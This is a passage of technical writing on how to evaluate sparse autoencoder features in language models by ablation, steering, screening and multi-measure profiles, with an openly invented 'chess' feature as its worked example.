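A feature may pass both ablation and steering tests yet have no role in the model's normal behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from earlier work, a direction that combines two parts. One part varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output. The other affects the output but is normally dormant.

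The same arrangement could make both ablation and steering give misleading results for an SAE feature. Suppose x tracks the concept, y is zero on all real prompts, and the output equals y. A feature has decoder direction (0.8, 0.6) and fires with an activation of 5 when x is high. Ablation subtracts (4, 3), which lowers the output by 3, and steering by 5 units raises it by 3, even though the output never depends on the concept on real prompts. Repeating both edits with only the first part of the direction, (0.8, 0), would reveal the problem, because neither edit would change the output. SAE training makes such directions unlikely but doesn't rule them out.

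### An invented feature, from weights to side effects

The feature in this example and all its results are invented. A researcher wants to know whether feature 4071, labelled "chess", is suitable for monitoring and steering.

1. **Weights.** The feature's cosine similarity with a direction estimated from chess texts is +0.46. Its nearest neighbour is feature 9120, with a cosine of 0.55.
2. **Fired fraction.** Feature 4071 fires on 62 of 100 chess passages and on 9 of 100 passages about other board games. Feature 9120 fires on 31 of the 38 chess passages that it misses, and on 40 of the 62 that it catches. This suggests that the SAE has split the concept.
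3. **Gradient.** On the 40 passages where both features fire, the gradient predicts that removing feature 4071 will lower the right answer's logit by only 0.1.
4. **Ablation.** Removing feature 4071 lowers the logit by 0.2, and removing feature 9120 lowers it by 0.1. Removing both lowers it by 1.1, far more than the sum of 0.3. Removing two control features that fire about as strongly lowers it by 0.1.
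5. **Steering.** The researcher adds the feature to neutral prompts at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times its largest natural activation, and subtracts it at the same four strengths. Chess appears in 1 per cent of unsteered texts. Adding the feature raises this to 6, 38 and 71 per cent at the first three strengths, and at the fourth the text just repeats "chess". Subtracting it introduces no other recognisable topic.
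6. **Side effects.** Accuracy on unrelated questions falls by 1 percentage point at strength 1 and by 7 points at strength 2. A random direction of the same length lowers it by 1 and 2 points.

This is the second pattern in the table, in which ablation has hardly any effect but steering works, and the joint ablation suggests that redundancy is the reason. For monitoring, the researcher should read both features, which together catch 93 of the 100 chess passages, and check how many false alarms feature 9120 adds. For steering, strength 1 is safer because strength 2 does more damage than a random push of the same size. The label still needs to be refined. If all nine false alarms are about draughts, for instance, the feature may represent games played on a chequered board.

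### Checking what the early screens discarded

A researcher who kept only features with a single-ablation effect of at least 0.5 would have rejected feature 4071 and never steered with it. Real screens can be much stricter. Khan and colleagues kept only the 300 features in each dictionary that fired most distinctively, discarding 98.2 to 99.8 per cent of features before any intervention. Arad and colleagues found that few features score well on both the input and output side, so a screen based on firing may discard many of the features that steer best.

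Researchers can estimate how many features a screen misses by running the later tests on a random sample of the rejects. Suppose a screen keeps 300 of 16,384 features and the researcher tests 300 of the 16,084 rejects. If none passes, the pass rate among all the rejects is below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That still allows for up to about 160 missed features, more than half as many as the screen kept. If three pass, the best estimate is about 160 missed features. Steering with all 300 sampled features at eight strengths would take 240,000 generations, so the researcher may prefer to use fewer strengths and follow up only on features that show some effect.

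A random sample of the rejected features can estimate how many the screen missed, but it will probably not include a rare feature with a very large effect. To address this, Kramár and colleagues intervene on random subsets of the rejected components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't, which gives an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be. They tested this on neurons and parts of attention heads in models of up to 12 billion parameters, not on SAE features.

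Removing random subsets of features can also reveal redundancy. In the min(1, a + b) example, suppose each feature is removed with probability one half. When a is removed, the average output is 0.5, because b is also removed half the time. When a is kept, the output is always 1. The difference of 0.5 shows that a matters, although removing it alone has no effect. With thousands of features, removing half of them would damage the model too much, so the subsets would have to be smaller and the difference would be harder to detect.

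### A profile instead of one score

The results for feature 4071 would lose most of their value if the researcher averaged them. A middling score could mean moderate results on every test, or excellent steering with no effect from single ablation, and these call for different decisions. A profile that lists each result separately avoids this. It should give

- the signed cosine, with the source of the reference direction;
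- the fired fraction and the false alarm rate;
- the effects of single and joint ablation;
- the steering result and side effects at each strength;
- the results for matched controls and for a method that doesn't use an SAE.

Comparing SAE features with hidden states can change the conclusion. On a benchmark for controlling a model's output language, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for a difference-in-means direction taken from hidden states and 42.3 for one taken from SAE features. The two directions came from different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

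A profile should also identify the SAE version and the prompts. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that in one set of sentiment tests on Gemma-2-2B, F1 rose by 37.19 points with one prompt template and by 2.96 with another. For studies that compare SAEs trained from different seeds, Li suggests reporting both how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output and how many have similar decoder directions.

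The best argument for a single score is that some decisions require a ranking. Someone who has trained 50 SAEs and can release only one must rank them, and 50 separate profiles don't provide a ranking. But the ranking depends on how the score weights each measure. The table illustrates this with two invented dictionaries, each scored from 0 to 1 on detection and control.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
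|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Control | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Score for monitoring (80% detection) | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Score for steering (80% control) | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Equal weights favour dictionary B, which would be the wrong choice for monitoring. Even the sign of a weight can depend on the use. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of features that represent a text's language. Controlling the language of a model's answers requires strengthening this information, but searching for documents by meaning across languages works better without it.

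A ranking is therefore reasonable for a stated use, if researchers fix the weights before seeing the results and also publish the separate measurements. Kramár and colleagues do something similar when they compare methods for finding important components. They summarise the compute each method needs in one number, but they also publish the full curves and warn that other users may want different weights. The measurements also have to be sound. An average of SAEBench's six metrics would include the two that Chanin advises against using.

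Another option is to set minimum standards. A team that wants to steer could reject every dictionary with a detection score below 0.3 and rank the rest by control. The team would still have to justify the cut-off, but a high control score could no longer make up for very poor detection.
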